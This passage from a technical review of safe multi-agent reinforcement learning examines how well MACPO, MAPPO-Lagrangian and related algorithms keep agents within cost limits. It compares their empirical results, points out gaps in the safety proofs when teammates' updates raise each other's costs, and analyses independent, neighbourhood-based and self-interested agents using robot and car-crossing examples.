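| Ant MultiGoal-2 | two or more | 59.42 (122) | −0.07 | 76.27 (127) | 1.17 | 86.57 | 3.72 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian finished within the cost limit of 25 on all four velocity tasks, and MACPO on three. On the fourth, MACPO's average cost was 25.29, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 2.43, so the true average could be above or below the limit. On the other three tasks, neither algorithm's average cost exceeded 4 at any checkpoint. This is the best published evidence for safety throughout training, and the agents were already within the limit at the first checkpoint, as the theorem requires. However, the evidence is weakened by another summary in the same paper, which gives MACPO's mean peak cost on the velocity tasks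 as 79, although the four peaks in the table average 7.5.

MACPO's low costs on the first three tasks are weak evidence that its constraint works. Its average cost never came near the limit of 25, so if the algorithm measured cost on the same scale, the limit never restricted an update. MACPO also earned only about a third of MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward on these tasks, which suggests that it learned too slowly to reach speeds where the limit would matter. On the six-agent HalfCheetah it learned more, and its cost rose to the limit and stayed close to it, which is how CPO is designed to behave.

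MAPPO-Lagrangian also left most of its allowance unused. When an agent is far below its limit, its multiplier should fall until the agent uses some of the slack to gain reward. Patel and Truong list a starting multiplier of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001, a hundredth of the step size in the original experiments. The multiplier may have barely moved, in which case these runs tested a nearly fixed penalty that happened to suit the tasks.

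On MultiGoal-0, even the algorithms that ignore cost incurred none, so the task does not test safety. On the other two MultiGoal tasks, every algorithm, including Co2PO, exceeded the limit in every evaluation episode. MACPO gave up almost all reward, and its cost was still two to three times the limit. On MultiGoal-1, HAPPO, which ignores cost, had a lower final cost than either safe algorithm and more than four times the reward. Three million steps may be too few for these tasks, but the results are a reason for caution about relying on the constraint when a team starts out unsafe.

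On the velocity tasks, Co2PO finished training with low average costs but greatly exceeded the limit along the way. Its final costs were 9 to 15, and its best reward within the limit was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. However, its costs peaked at 126 to 154, five to six times the limit, and 29% to 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the limit. Patel and Truong describe the early violations as deliberate, because they let the agents explore, and accept that some real systems could not tolerate them.

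### Counting safe episodes

Zheng and colleagues trained each algorithm with six seeds and counted the episodes in which the team never broke its shared constraint, a stricter measure than an average. In the transport task, three agents push a package around obstacles to a goal and must keep the package at least 2 centimetres clear of them. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two narrow openings and must stay close enough to remain in contact. Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the percentage in which the team also reached its goal.

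| Task | Agents | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 3 | 10.4 / 8.8 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 33.4 / 7.0 | 82.0 / 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 3 | 4.5 / 2.5 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 22.8 / 4.5 | 55.4 / 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 3 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 0.0 | 21.2 / 2.2 | 17.4 / 3.5 |
| Navigation | 4 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 31.3 / 4.4 | 56.6 / 32.8 | 54.7 / 43.9 |

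MACPO never reached the goal in the transport task, and with one obstacle it violated the constraint about as often as MAPPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian did better, but it still violated the constraint in two thirds or more of the transport episodes. These percentages don't show whether either algorithm exceeded its limit on average cost, but they show that such a limit may be of little use to someone who needs the package to arrive intact.

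The methods kept to the limit much better in a traffic task, where six agents decide how many vehicles to let into a shared central area that should hold no more than about 8,786. MACPO kept the area within its capacity in all its evaluation runs, and MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it for only about 1% as long as MAPPO did. MACPO completed 48% as many trips as MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian 43% and SafeDiSTL 71%. The tasks differ in that any traffic agent can lower the shared cost by admitting fewer vehicles, whatever the others do, while a robot pushing a package can steer it clear of an obstacle only if its teammates push in compatible directions. A sequence of separate updates may not find that combination.

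Zhang and colleagues found that existing algorithms train unstably when safety means zero violation, and they developed Def-MARL to avoid this. It uses the epigraph form of a constrained problem, which adds a variable that bounds the objective and so treats the objective as one more constraint. They report that Def-MARL trained stably and had the best overall performance on eight tasks in two simulators, and they also used it to fly small quadcopters. Their criticism applies to constrained algorithms generally, so it is not a separate result for MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian. All of the results for those two algorithms in this section come from simulation.

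### Does the reward ever fall?

The reward falls during training in the two studies that allow a check. Patel and Truong report both the final reward and the best reward at any checkpoint within the limit. If the reward never fell, the best checkpoint would be the last one.

| Velocity task | MACPO, best | MACPO, final | MAPPO-Lagrangian, best | MAPPO-Lagrangian, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2x3 | 663 | 657 | 1,904 | 1,882 |
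| Ant, 2x4 | 493 | 378 | 1,315 | 1,038 |
| Ant, 4x2 | 559 | 459 | 1,374 | 1,253 |
| HalfCheetah, 6x1 | 1,236 | 1,159 | 1,778 | 1,754 |

Even an algorithm that improves steadily is likely to show small gaps, because each checkpoint's reward is a noisy estimate and the highest of many is probably an overestimate. MACPO's drops of 23% and 18% on the Ant tasks are harder to explain by noise, since they are four to five times the standard deviation of its final reward across runs. MACPO probably didn't lose this reward by trying to get back within the cost limit of 25, because its average cost on these tasks never rose above 2.

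The comparison is not an exact test of the theorem. The theorem concerns the discounted reward of the randomized policies that the agents train with, but Patel and Truong had each agent take a fixed action in each state and summed rewards without a discount. The reward of the randomized policies could in principle have kept rising while the reward of the fixed-action versions fell.

The other evidence comes from the robot hands. Zhao and colleagues report that on the task of rotating two objects, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost dropped suddenly and its reward suffered badly. Something similar happened to MAFOCOPS, but its reward recovered to an acceptable level. A multiplier that rises late and then overshoots would be expected to produce this behaviour. MACPO's reward stayed relatively stable, but its final performance was worse than MAFOCOPS's.

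### How much weight the count can bear

The next table counts the tasks on which each algorithm finished within its cost limit. It leaves out MultiGoal-0, where no algorithm incurred any cost; Zheng and colleagues' tasks, for which they report no average cost against a limit; and the robot hands and arms, for which the reports give no per-task results.

| Study | Tasks | Agents | Limit | Seeds | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
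|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 9 | 2–6 | 0.2, 1 or 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13 | 2–8 | 25 to 80 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Patel and Truong | 6 | 2–6 on the velocity tasks | 25 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | | | | 25 | 26 |

The success rate of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 22 of the successes for each algorithm come from two studies that share an author, Yaodong Yang, and that present their results as curves with a general statement that the limits held. In the study with no author from MACPO's team, MACPO succeeded on half of the tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on two thirds. Even that study's benchmark and baseline code are not fully independent, because Yang also co-wrote the Safety-Gymnasium paper.

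Independent tests have their own problems, because researchers who propose a new method have little reason to improve the old ones. Patel and Truong fairly used SafePO's standard settings for the baselines, but they trained Co2PO with a policy learning rate more than five times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian. With only 3 million steps, that alone could explain part of Co2PO's lead. Zheng and colleagues gave each agent a separate network in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, while in MAPPO and SafeDiSTL the team shared one network that could learn from every agent's data. Their version of MAPPO-Lagrangian also resets its multipliers before each agent's update, as in the original pseudocode, and this resetting keeps the penalty weak.

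Small choices of this kind can decide a result. In an ablation study of their own method, Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of updating the multiplier. With fixed steps, one variant avoided violations in 90% of navigation episodes. With Adam, a common optimizer that adapts its step sizes, the same variant avoided them in 12%. A difference between two algorithms in one of these tables could easily come from their optimizers.

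With so few seeds, an algorithm that never broke its limit in the experiments could still break it often. If an algorithm broke its limit in 45% of training runs, all five runs in a set of five would still stay within it about one time in 20. With three runs, a failure rate of 63% would give the same chance. Zhao and colleagues plot the median of five runs, which can be within the limit even if two of the runs exceed it.

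An average over runs can hide a run that is unsafe throughout training. Suppose the limit is 1, and at each iteration four runs have a cost of 0 and the fifth has a cost of 4. The average is 0.8, which is below the limit. Averages over agents can hide violations too. Patel and Truong average the cost over the team, as SafePO does, so two robots with costs of 0 and 48 would pass a limit of 25. Under the theory, each agent has its own limit, so the second robot would be unsafe. Averages over episodes can also hide violations, as Tetteh and Fleming's measurements showed for single agents.

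The theorem limits the discounted total cost, whereas the experiments test a limit on the undiscounted cost of an episode, which is a more sensible target. Patel and Truong used a discount factor of 0.96 and a cost limit of 25. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost can never exceed $1/(1-0.96) = 25$, so every possible policy would satisfy the theoretical constraint, including HAPPO's, which had an episode cost of 740.

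The choice of robots matters most for anyone hoping to apply these results to a warehouse. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and the velocity tasks, the agents are limbs of one body, so when the robot comes too close to a wall, all of them are too close to it. Each agent therefore has its own reason to avoid causing harm. The most serious failure of the safety proof occurs when one agent can harm another at no cost to itself, as robot 2 did when it boxed in robot 1. Limbs that share a cost cannot fail in that way, although they can still use up the same slack several times over. Of the tasks in the count, the more serious failure could occur only in the MultiGoal tasks, where the robots have separate bodies. Both algorithms exceeded the limit on the two MultiGoal tasks that test safety. The algorithms that ignore cost failed there too, so we cannot tell from these results whether the proof was flawed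 or the task was too hard for the training time.

Having a theorem has so far been a poor guide to which algorithm will be safe in practice. MACPO, which has one, met the limit on one fewer task in the count than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which does not. MACPO also had fewer episodes without violations in both the transport and the navigation task, though it was marginally safer in the traffic task. Ray and colleagues had found the same pattern with single agents, where methods with learned multipliers kept their limits far better than CPO.

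### What nobody has measured

None of these studies reports the share of training iterations in which every agent's cost was within its limit, which should be 100% under Theorem 4.4. The closest evidence is the peak costs that Patel and Truong report. To measure the share, a researcher would evaluate the joint policy on fresh episodes after each iteration, with the agents still sampling their actions, and compare each agent's cost with its own limit separately for each run. The extra simulation would be feasible, since a run of 3 million steps with batches of 16,000 has fewer than 200 iterations. The same evaluations would show how often the reward fell by more than the noise.

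None of the studies compares the theoretical bound with the cost that followed. On the simulated robots this would be a poor test, because the bound is so loose that no result could contradict it. Measuring the error in MACPO's cost predictions would be more informative. MACPO already predicts each agent's cost before every update, so researchers could record that prediction and the true cost after the whole team has updated, then repeat the update with the teammates' policies held fixed. The difference between the two results would show how much of the error comes from teammates' updates, which the published proof leaves out.

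## What happens when agents learn independently?

In MACPO, one training program updates every agent's policy and can read all the agents' data. Some teams may have no such program, for instance when robots from several suppliers share a warehouse and the suppliers won't pool their data. The robots can still earn a shared reward, but each updates its policy from its own experience, at the same time as the others, and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

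### What the sequential scheme passes between agents

MACPO's sequential updates take a good deal of communication. The table lists what Algorithm 1 and its reweighting step supply to each agent.

| What the agent receives | What it uses it for | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The joint advantage of each recorded action | Scoring its own candidate policies | The agents' gains no longer add up to the team's gain |
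| Its predecessors' probability ratios | Reweighting old records to fit the new policies | In the two-agent game, both agents can switch to action 1, and the reward falls to −1 |
| Every agent's slack, cost coefficient and KL step so far | Computing its radius | It cannot tell how far it may move before a teammate breaks a limit |
| A turn in the order | Updating after its predecessors have finished | Several agents can use up the same slack |

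The joint advantage is the easiest of these to replace. Gu and colleagues estimate it from the shared reward and the predicted values of successive states, without using the other agents' actions. An agent that sees the full state and receives the team's reward can compute the same estimate alone. If agents see only part of the state, they can pool their estimates. In *Networked Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning for Low-carbon Demand Management in Distribution Network* (2023), each agent estimates the global advantage with its own neural network and exchanges information with its neighbours until the estimates agree.

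The ratios are harder to replace, because each agent must pass on one number for every recorded step, or 16,000 numbers per handover with a batch of 16,000 steps. Agents with the same random seed can draw the same random order without a coordinator, but they still have to wait for each other.

The repaired cost condition would need another row in the table, because each agent must also know how its actions affect the other agents' costs.

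### Small steps can still protect the reward

No agent changes its policy while the team gathers data, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Agent $i$ can estimate the reward advantage of its own actions, which is the joint advantage averaged over its teammates' old policies. From that it can compute $G^i$, the surrogate gain from its new policy if the other agents keep their old ones.

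When all agents change their policies at once, the sum of these gains only approximates the true gain. In the two-agent game, suppose both agents start by always choosing action 0 and then switch to choosing action 1 with probability $h$. Each agent's predicted gain is $2h$, and the sum, $4h$, exceeds the true gain by $5h^2$. The error is second order in $h$ because it arises only when both agents choose 1, which happens with probability $h^2$.

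This is true of any shared reward. Let $\alpha_i$ be agent $i$'s largest probability, over all states, of disagreeing with its old policy, and let $M$ be the largest absolute joint advantage. Agent $i$'s change shifts the average advantage in a state by at most $2M\alpha_i$, and agent $j$'s change can alter that shift by at most a fraction $2\alpha_j$. Each pair of agents therefore contributes an error of at most $4M\alpha_i\alpha_j$ per visit. The team also visits different states than before, which adds the error from Schulman and colleagues' bound, with the sum of all the agents' $\alpha_i$ in place of a single agent's. Together these give

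$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^n G^i(\pi'^i) - \frac{4M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\Big)^2 .$$

The square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares, so

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, G^i(\pi'^i) - \frac{4nM}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha_i^2 \Big].$$

Each bracket depends on one agent's policy, so each agent can maximize its own bracket without communicating with the others. Keeping the old policy makes the bracket zero, so the maximum is never negative and the shared reward cannot fall. The agents only need to agree on $n$ and on a value for $M$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, $M = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough.

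The two-agent game has a single decision, so $\gamma$ counts as 0, and $M$ is 2. Each agent maximizes $2h - 16h^2$ and raises its probability of choosing 1 to 0.0625. The expected reward rises from 0 to about 0.23.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, MAPPO, which also updates all agents at once, has an error proportional to $\alpha$. The bound above is tighter because it adds up all the agents' predicted gains.

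The independent update has a larger penalty than the sequential one, and the gap grows with the number of agents, $n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $M = 1$ and 50–50 choices, the sequential update penalizes a change of $\alpha$ by about $79{,}200\,\alpha^2$, while the independent update penalizes it by $40{,}000\,n\alpha^2$. The two penalties are about the same for two agents, but the independent one is about four times as large for eight, so eight independent agents would take steps about a quarter as long as under the sequential update.

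Two papers from 2022 prove such guarantees for each update, but only for reward. Sun and colleagues show in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* that independent agents can improve the team's reward monotonically if a trust region covers all their policies together. They recommend setting PPO's clipping range according to the number of agents. Su and Lu's *Decentralized Policy Optimization* gives each agent an objective that it can maximize alone without lowering the team's reward.

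Independent agents may still end up with a poor joint policy. If both agents in the game start at action 0 and keep taking the same small steps, they approach the equilibrium in which each chooses 0 with probability 0.6, for a reward of 0.8. Agents that take turns updating earn 2 after one round. Taking turns breaks the symmetry between the agents, which persists when both apply the same rule to the same data.

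### Why costs are different

Gu and colleagues conclude from Lemma 4.3 that when all policy changes are small enough, each agent can improve by considering only its own surrogate reward and costs. If so, independent learners could also stay within their cost limits by taking small steps. Yet the same paper gives an example of one agent harming others later. A car that runs a red light may not endanger other cars at once, but the traffic it causes may soon do so.

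Suppose agent $i$ applies the single-agent cost bound while its teammates also change their policies. The exact change in its cost is

$$J^i(\pi') - J^i(\pi) = \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_{\mathbf a} \pi'(\mathbf a \mid s)\, A^i_\pi(s, \mathbf a),$$

where $A^i_\pi(s,\mathbf a)$ is its joint-action cost advantage. The single-agent bound assumes that the teammates still follow their old policies $\pi^{-i}$. In each state, it therefore leaves out

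$$\sum_{a_i} \pi'^i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{a_{-i}} \big[\pi'^{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) - \pi^{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\big] A^i_\pi(s, \mathbf a),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The absolute differences in the square brackets add up to at most twice the probability that some teammate disagrees with its old policy. Multiplying by the largest joint-action advantage $M_i$, and by the total discounted number of visits $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives

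$$|\text{missing term}| \le \frac{2M_i}{1-\gamma} \sum_{l \ne i} \alpha_l .$$

This term is first order in the teammates' changes. It arises because no agent accounts for robot 2's effect on robot 1's cost. The shared reward has no such term because each agent includes its own effect on the reward when it computes its gain.

The missing term can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose robot 2 blocks an aisle with probability 0.5 at each step, and whenever it does, robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, robot 1's joint-action cost advantage is +0.495 when robot 2 blocks the aisle and −0.495 when it doesn't. If robot 2 raises its probability to 0.51, robot 1's expected discounted cost rises by 0.99, from 49.5 to 50.49. The formula gives the same increase, $2 \times 0.495 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99$. Robot 1's own actions don't affect the cost, so the change given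 by its single-agent bound is zero. With a KL limit of 0.0065, robot 2 could raise the cost by about 5.6 in one round.

Robot 1 can't calculate this term from its own data, because the calculation requires robot 2's next policy and the effect of robot 2's actions on robot 1's cost. After the update, robot 1 can measure the rise in its cost, but it can't determine from its records whether a teammate or something else in the warehouse caused it.

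The agents could agree in advance on a largest step and leave a margin for it below their limits. This protects robot 1 for one round. Robot 2 can take another step of the same size in the next round, and robot 1 cannot lower its cost to restore the margin. To guarantee safety in every round without further communication, the agents would have to limit their total movement for the whole of training. The same calculation, measured from a safe starting policy $\pi_0$, gives

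$$J^i(\pi_k) \le J^i(\pi_0) + \frac{2M_i}{1-\gamma} \sum_{l=1}^n \alpha_l ,$$

where $\alpha_l$ now measures how far agent $l$ has moved since the start. With two agents, $M_i = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an initial slack of 1, each agent could never change the probability of any action by more than 0.0025. This guarantee is valid but allows practically no learning.

Independent learners can do better if they all observe one shared cost. Each agent then counts its own effect on that cost, and the error is second-order, as with the reward. If the agents know the slack and each uses at most $1/n$ of it, including its own second-order penalty, the team stays within the limit. In the earlier example, ten robots each entered a walkway with probability 0.1, under a limit of 1.02 on the expected number inside. Each robot may raise its probability to 0.102, which brings the expected number to exactly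 1.02.

Dividing the slack equally can waste some of it, because one robot cannot use a share that another doesn't need. At the crossing, where every collision counts against both robots, the waste is tiny. If both robots start with a 0.5 probability of going, each can approach 0.55, for a reward of about 1.10. If one robot instead used all the slack by going with probability 0.6, the reward would also be 1.10.

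### Guarantees about where learning ends

Some methods come with guarantees about the joint policy at the end of training but don't keep every earlier policy feasible. One group of these results covers constrained Markov potential games. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its expected reward changes by the same amount as a single function of the joint policy, called the potential. A team with a shared reward always meets this condition, with the expected reward as the potential. The constrained version adds cost limits, and the aim is a joint policy that no agent can improve alone while staying within them.

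Alatur and colleagues' algorithm lets only one agent change its policy in each round, which makes every teammate's $\alpha_l$ and the missing term zero. That agent must still respect every limit that its change affects, which is easier when the team has common costs than when each robot knows only its own costs.

This method needs little communication, but the agents must compare their gains to decide which one changes its policy, so they aren't learning independently. If they stop when no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds is at most the range of possible total rewards divided by $\varepsilon$. For total rewards between 0 and 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is up to 1,000 rounds. In each round, every agent solves a single-agent problem, but only one uses its solution.

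*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents an algorithm in which all agents update at the same time instead of taking turns. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and its own rewards. A penalty keeps each new policy close to the current one, and the updates switch between improving the reward and reducing the cost. Under technical conditions on the constraints, the agents converge to an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium.

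Other methods have weaker aims. Safe Dec-PG, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, searches for a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where changing the policies can't increase the Lagrangian and changing the multipliers can't decrease it. It has no central controller, and agents communicate with their neighbours over a network. Gu and colleagues object that reaching a consensus amounts to making neighbours share parameters, which can rule out the best joint policies. Kuba and colleagues' example of agents that must split into two groups shows how bad this can be. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that Safe Dec-PG also assumes every agent can see the global state, and they make the same criticism of the work on Markov potential games.

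### Learning from neighbours

Agents can also share information only with those nearby, a middle ground between using a central coordinator and not communicating. In a large warehouse, a robot at one end has little immediate effect on a robot at the other. If influence travels one hop through the network per step, an agent more than $\kappa$ hops away from a robot cannot affect that robot's reward or cost for the first $\kappa$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring that agent changes the robot's predicted discounted total reward by at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

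Discounting alone makes this bound shrink very slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 3$, it is 96 out of a possible 100, and it falls below 1 only at about 460 hops. Neighbourhood methods are therefore useful mainly where influence also fades as it spreads. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) shows that influence fades exponentially when a matrix describing how strongly the agents affect each other has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) below 1. The matrix depends on the agents' policies as well as on the environment. Making policies more random strengthens the decay but lowers reward, so a team that satisfies the condition at first can violate it as its policies become less random during learning.

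### Scal-MAPPO-L

In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues, including MACPO co-author Yaodong Yang, keep MACPO's sequential updates but replace global information with information from agents up to $\kappa$ hops away. They assume that correlations between agents decay with distance, which lets them bound the information lost by truncating the advantage. They claim that the joint policy improves and the safety constraints hold when agents update in turn. Their practical algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian (Scal-MAPPO-L), penalizes cost.

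The decay assumption limits the influence of distant agents, but the robot that blocks an aisle is usually a neighbour, so the assumption doesn't supply the term missing from Lemma 4.3. If a neighbourhood method bounds each agent's cost with the own-action advantage, as MACPO does, its cost guarantee fails because the same term is missing. A sound version would use the advantage over the neighbourhood's joint actions and make each agent account for its effect on its neighbours' costs.

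Truncation also adds an error: if the truncated cost advantage can be wrong by up to $e$, the predicted change in cost can be wrong by up to $2e\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ when the team's policy changes by $\alpha$. The error and the predicted change both shrink in proportion to the step, so smaller steps don't make the error negligible by comparison. With $e = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can reach 1, five times the limit that Gu and colleagues set for their Ant robots.

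In their NeurIPS slides, Zhang, Li and colleagues report that Scal-MAPPO-L improved considerably on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo when $\kappa$ was at least 3. In some environments it came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian or did better. One of the tasks is the 4x2 Ant, which has four agents. In a connected network of four agents, no two are more than three hops apart. If the hops run from agent to agent, $\kappa = 3$ gives each leg information about the whole robot, so the result doesn't show that local information is enough.

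### Multipliers that neighbours share

Two other neighbourhood methods use Lagrange multipliers and do account for effects on neighbours. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying and colleagues, 2023), each agent estimates joint-action values for its neighbourhood, which depend on the states and actions of all agents within $\kappa$ hops. With exact quantities, the method approaches a first-order stationary point, from which no small change in the policies or multipliers helps, at a rate proportional to $T^{-2/3}$ after $T$ iterations. When agents learn from samples, the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 11 times as many. Ignoring agents beyond $\kappa$ hops adds an error that shrinks exponentially with $\kappa$.

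Dai and colleagues point out that this method needs every agent to know all the multipliers, which may reveal private information, and that its policies don't take neighbours into account. In their own algorithm, each agent's policy depends on the states and policy parameters of agents up to $\kappa_p$ hops away. Each agent's constraint is a lower limit on a discounted total, which works like an upper limit on a cost.

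An agent's update uses the rewards and constraint signals of all agents within $\kappa + 2\kappa_p$ hops, with each neighbour's constraint signal weighted by that neighbour's multiplier. In the aisle example, robot 2 would receive robot 1's costs and an estimate of its multiplier. If robot 1's cost exceeded its limit, its multiplier would rise and make crossing less attractive to robot 2. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, robot 1's multiplier affects only robot 1.

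The agents exchange their policy parameters and multipliers only with immediate neighbours, over a separate network whose links can change over time. They also share their estimates of every other agent's parameters, and Dai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values. Each agent communicates with few others but has to store an estimate of every agent's parameters, so its memory use grows with the size of the team.

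The guarantee is that, with high probability, at least one iteration has a nearly stationary policy after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of sample runs per iteration also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many runs in total. Dai and colleagues state that this doesn't imply that the policy satisfies the constraints, and they leave a rate for the constraint violation to future work. All the multipliers start at zero, so as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, the penalty on cost grows only after a violation.

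The bound on truncation error is also very loose at the tested settings of 25 agents, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa = \kappa_p = 1$ and multipliers of up to 50. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound is more than four times the largest possible policy gradient.

Dai and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated wireless network in which 25 transmitters on a 5-by-5 grid send packets to shared access points, and packets can fail if neighbours transmit at once. Each transmitter's discounted number of transmissions is limited to 3.56, out of a maximum of 10. All the algorithms started over the limit. Across 16 random seeds, Dai and colleagues report that theirs was the first to get within the limit, finished with the largest safety margin, and earned more reward than Ying and colleagues' method and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

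The test used sixteen seeds, far more than the five that Gu and colleagues used. But it is weak evidence about learning from neighbours alone, because three hops on this grid reach all 25 transmitters from any of the nine inner positions and at least 16 from any other. It also doesn't test the missing term, because any transmitter, unlike robot 1 in the aisle, can meet its budget by sending less, whatever its neighbours do.

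## What happens when other agents have their own goals or do not follow the procedure?

Independent learners can protect a shared reward without communicating because each agent accounts for its own effect on that reward. Cars or robots with different owners each have their own reward instead, and one may increase its reward by making another less safe.

### Improvement without a common objective

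If each agent $i$ has its own reward, it also has its own expected discounted total, $W^i(\pi)$. Monotonic improvement meant that a single number, $J$, never fell. With several totals, the closest substitute is to require that no agent's total falls, which forbids any update that helps one agent at another's expense. In a zero-sum game, where two agents' rewards always add up to zero, this forbids every update that changes either total.

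If all quantities are exact, an agent that updates in its turn can still avoid lowering its own total reward, but the gains may not accumulate. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1. A earns 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and B earns the opposite. Both start at 0. B switches to 1, then A switches to 1, then B switches back to 0, and then A does the same. Each update raises the updating agent's reward by 2, but after all four, both agents have the same choices and rewards as at the start.

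*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) notes that agents have no joint objective to optimize unless their game is fully cooperative. Markov potential games are a partial exception, because one function tracks how much each agent gains by changing only its own policy. In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu apply a Lagrange-multiplier method to such games when all agents face the same cost limit.

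The cost guarantee, unlike the reward guarantee, does not need a shared reward. The repaired condition for MACPO limits each agent's effect on everyone's costs and contains no reward term. If every agent obeyed it, the cost limits would hold whatever the agents were trying to maximize. But obeying it can mean giving up reward to keep another agent's costs within their limits, and a self-interested agent has no reason to do that.

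### A crossing where one car leaves the other no safe choice

Car 1 is at a crossing and can drive straight over or wait. Car 2 is turning across car 1's lane and can take the turn wide or cut the corner. Cutting the corner endangers car 1 even if car 1 waits. The table gives the probability of a collision.

| Car 1 | Car 2 turns wide | Car 2 cuts the corner |
|---|---|---|
| goes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| waits | 0 | 0.4 |

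Car 1 earns 1 for going and car 2 earns 1 for cutting the corner. A collision costs car 1 a full 1 but costs car 2, which is much heavier, only 0.2. Each car has a cost limit of 0.3. If car 1 goes with probability $p$ and car 2 cuts the corner with probability $q$, car 1's expected cost is

$$0.2\,p + 0.4\,q .$$

At first car 2 always turns wide and car 1 always goes. Car 1's cost is 0.2, and both cars are within their limits. Car 2 then switches to cutting the corner every time. Its reward rises from 0 to 1, and its own cost is at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it stays within its limit. But car 1's cost is now 0.6 if it goes and 0.4 if it waits, so every policy it could choose breaks its limit.

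Car 1's feasible policies depend on $q$. Up to $q = 0.25$, every policy is feasible. Beyond that, car 1 can go with probability at most $1.5 - 2q$, which falls to zero at $q = 0.75$. Above 0.75, it has no feasible policy. As in the aisle example, neither the neural-network version of MACPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian would prevent this. MACPO's recovery steps would only bring car 1 to a stop, which would still leave it 0.1 over its limit.

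In larger games, it can be hard even to find out whether a feasible policy exists. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan studies games where the accumulated cost must stay within limits at every moment. He notes that computing a feasible policy is then NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, which means no known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. His algorithms therefore compute approximate equilibria or apply only to games with a restricted structure.

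### Generalized Nash equilibrium

The usual goal in these games is a generalized Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which every agent is within its limits and none can gain by changing only its own policy while staying within them. *Equilibrium Computation of Generalized Nash Games* (2021) defines the problem as one in which each player's feasible set depends on the other players' strategies. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the players' choices affect each other's rewards but not which choices are allowed.

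The two cars have no generalized Nash equilibrium. Car 2 always gains by cutting the corner more often, and its own limit never prevents this, so it ends at $q = 1$, where car 1 has no feasible policy.

Suppose instead that both cars must respect car 1's limit, perhaps because a traffic authority holds them jointly responsible. Car 2 may then cut the corner only as often as $0.2p + 0.4q \le 0.3$ allows. This creates a line of equilibria, because when the cars use up the limit exactly, neither can increase its share.

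| Car 1 goes | Car 2 cuts the corner | Car 1's reward | Car 2's reward | Cost to car 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

If both cars start cautiously at $p = q = 0$ and take turns updating, whichever updates first claims as much as it can. The result is the top row if car 1 updates first and the bottom row if car 2 does. A proof that an algorithm reaches a generalized Nash equilibrium does not establish which of these outcomes the cars will get.

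It is easiest to prove that an equilibrium exists when the set of feasible joint policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible points is also feasible. The cars meet this condition, but the two robots at the earlier crossing, whose limit was also 0.3, don't. One robot may always go if the other goes 30% of the time, and the roles can be reversed. Halfway between these two points, both go 65% of the time and collide in 42% of crossings, which exceeds the limit. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) notes that such non-convex regions arise naturally when players randomize. Earlier existence results required either a convex joint region or a feasible response for every agent. The paper replaces these requirements with a weaker condition on the feasible set. Under this condition, an agent's best response can jump as the others change their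 policies, so the standard fixed-point proofs for continuous responses don't work.

### Safe on average over the whole run

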